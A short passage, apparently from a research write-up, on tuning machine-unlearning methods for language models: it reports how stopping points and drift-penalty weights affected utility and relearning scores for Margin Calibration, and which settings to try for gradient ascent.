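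Stopping earlier does not always give a usable model. Yin and colleagues tried shorter runs of Margin Calibration on the model that began with GradDiff. Its utility was 0.000 after 20 or 40 steps and 0.109 after the usual 80. Giving more weight to the penalty for drifting on general instructions worked better, raising utility to 0.221 and lowering the relearning score from 0.158 to 0.049. Matching utility can therefore require tuning each method's settings as well as its stopping point. GA has no drift penalty to adjust, so the main settings to try are its learning rate, batch size and stopping point.
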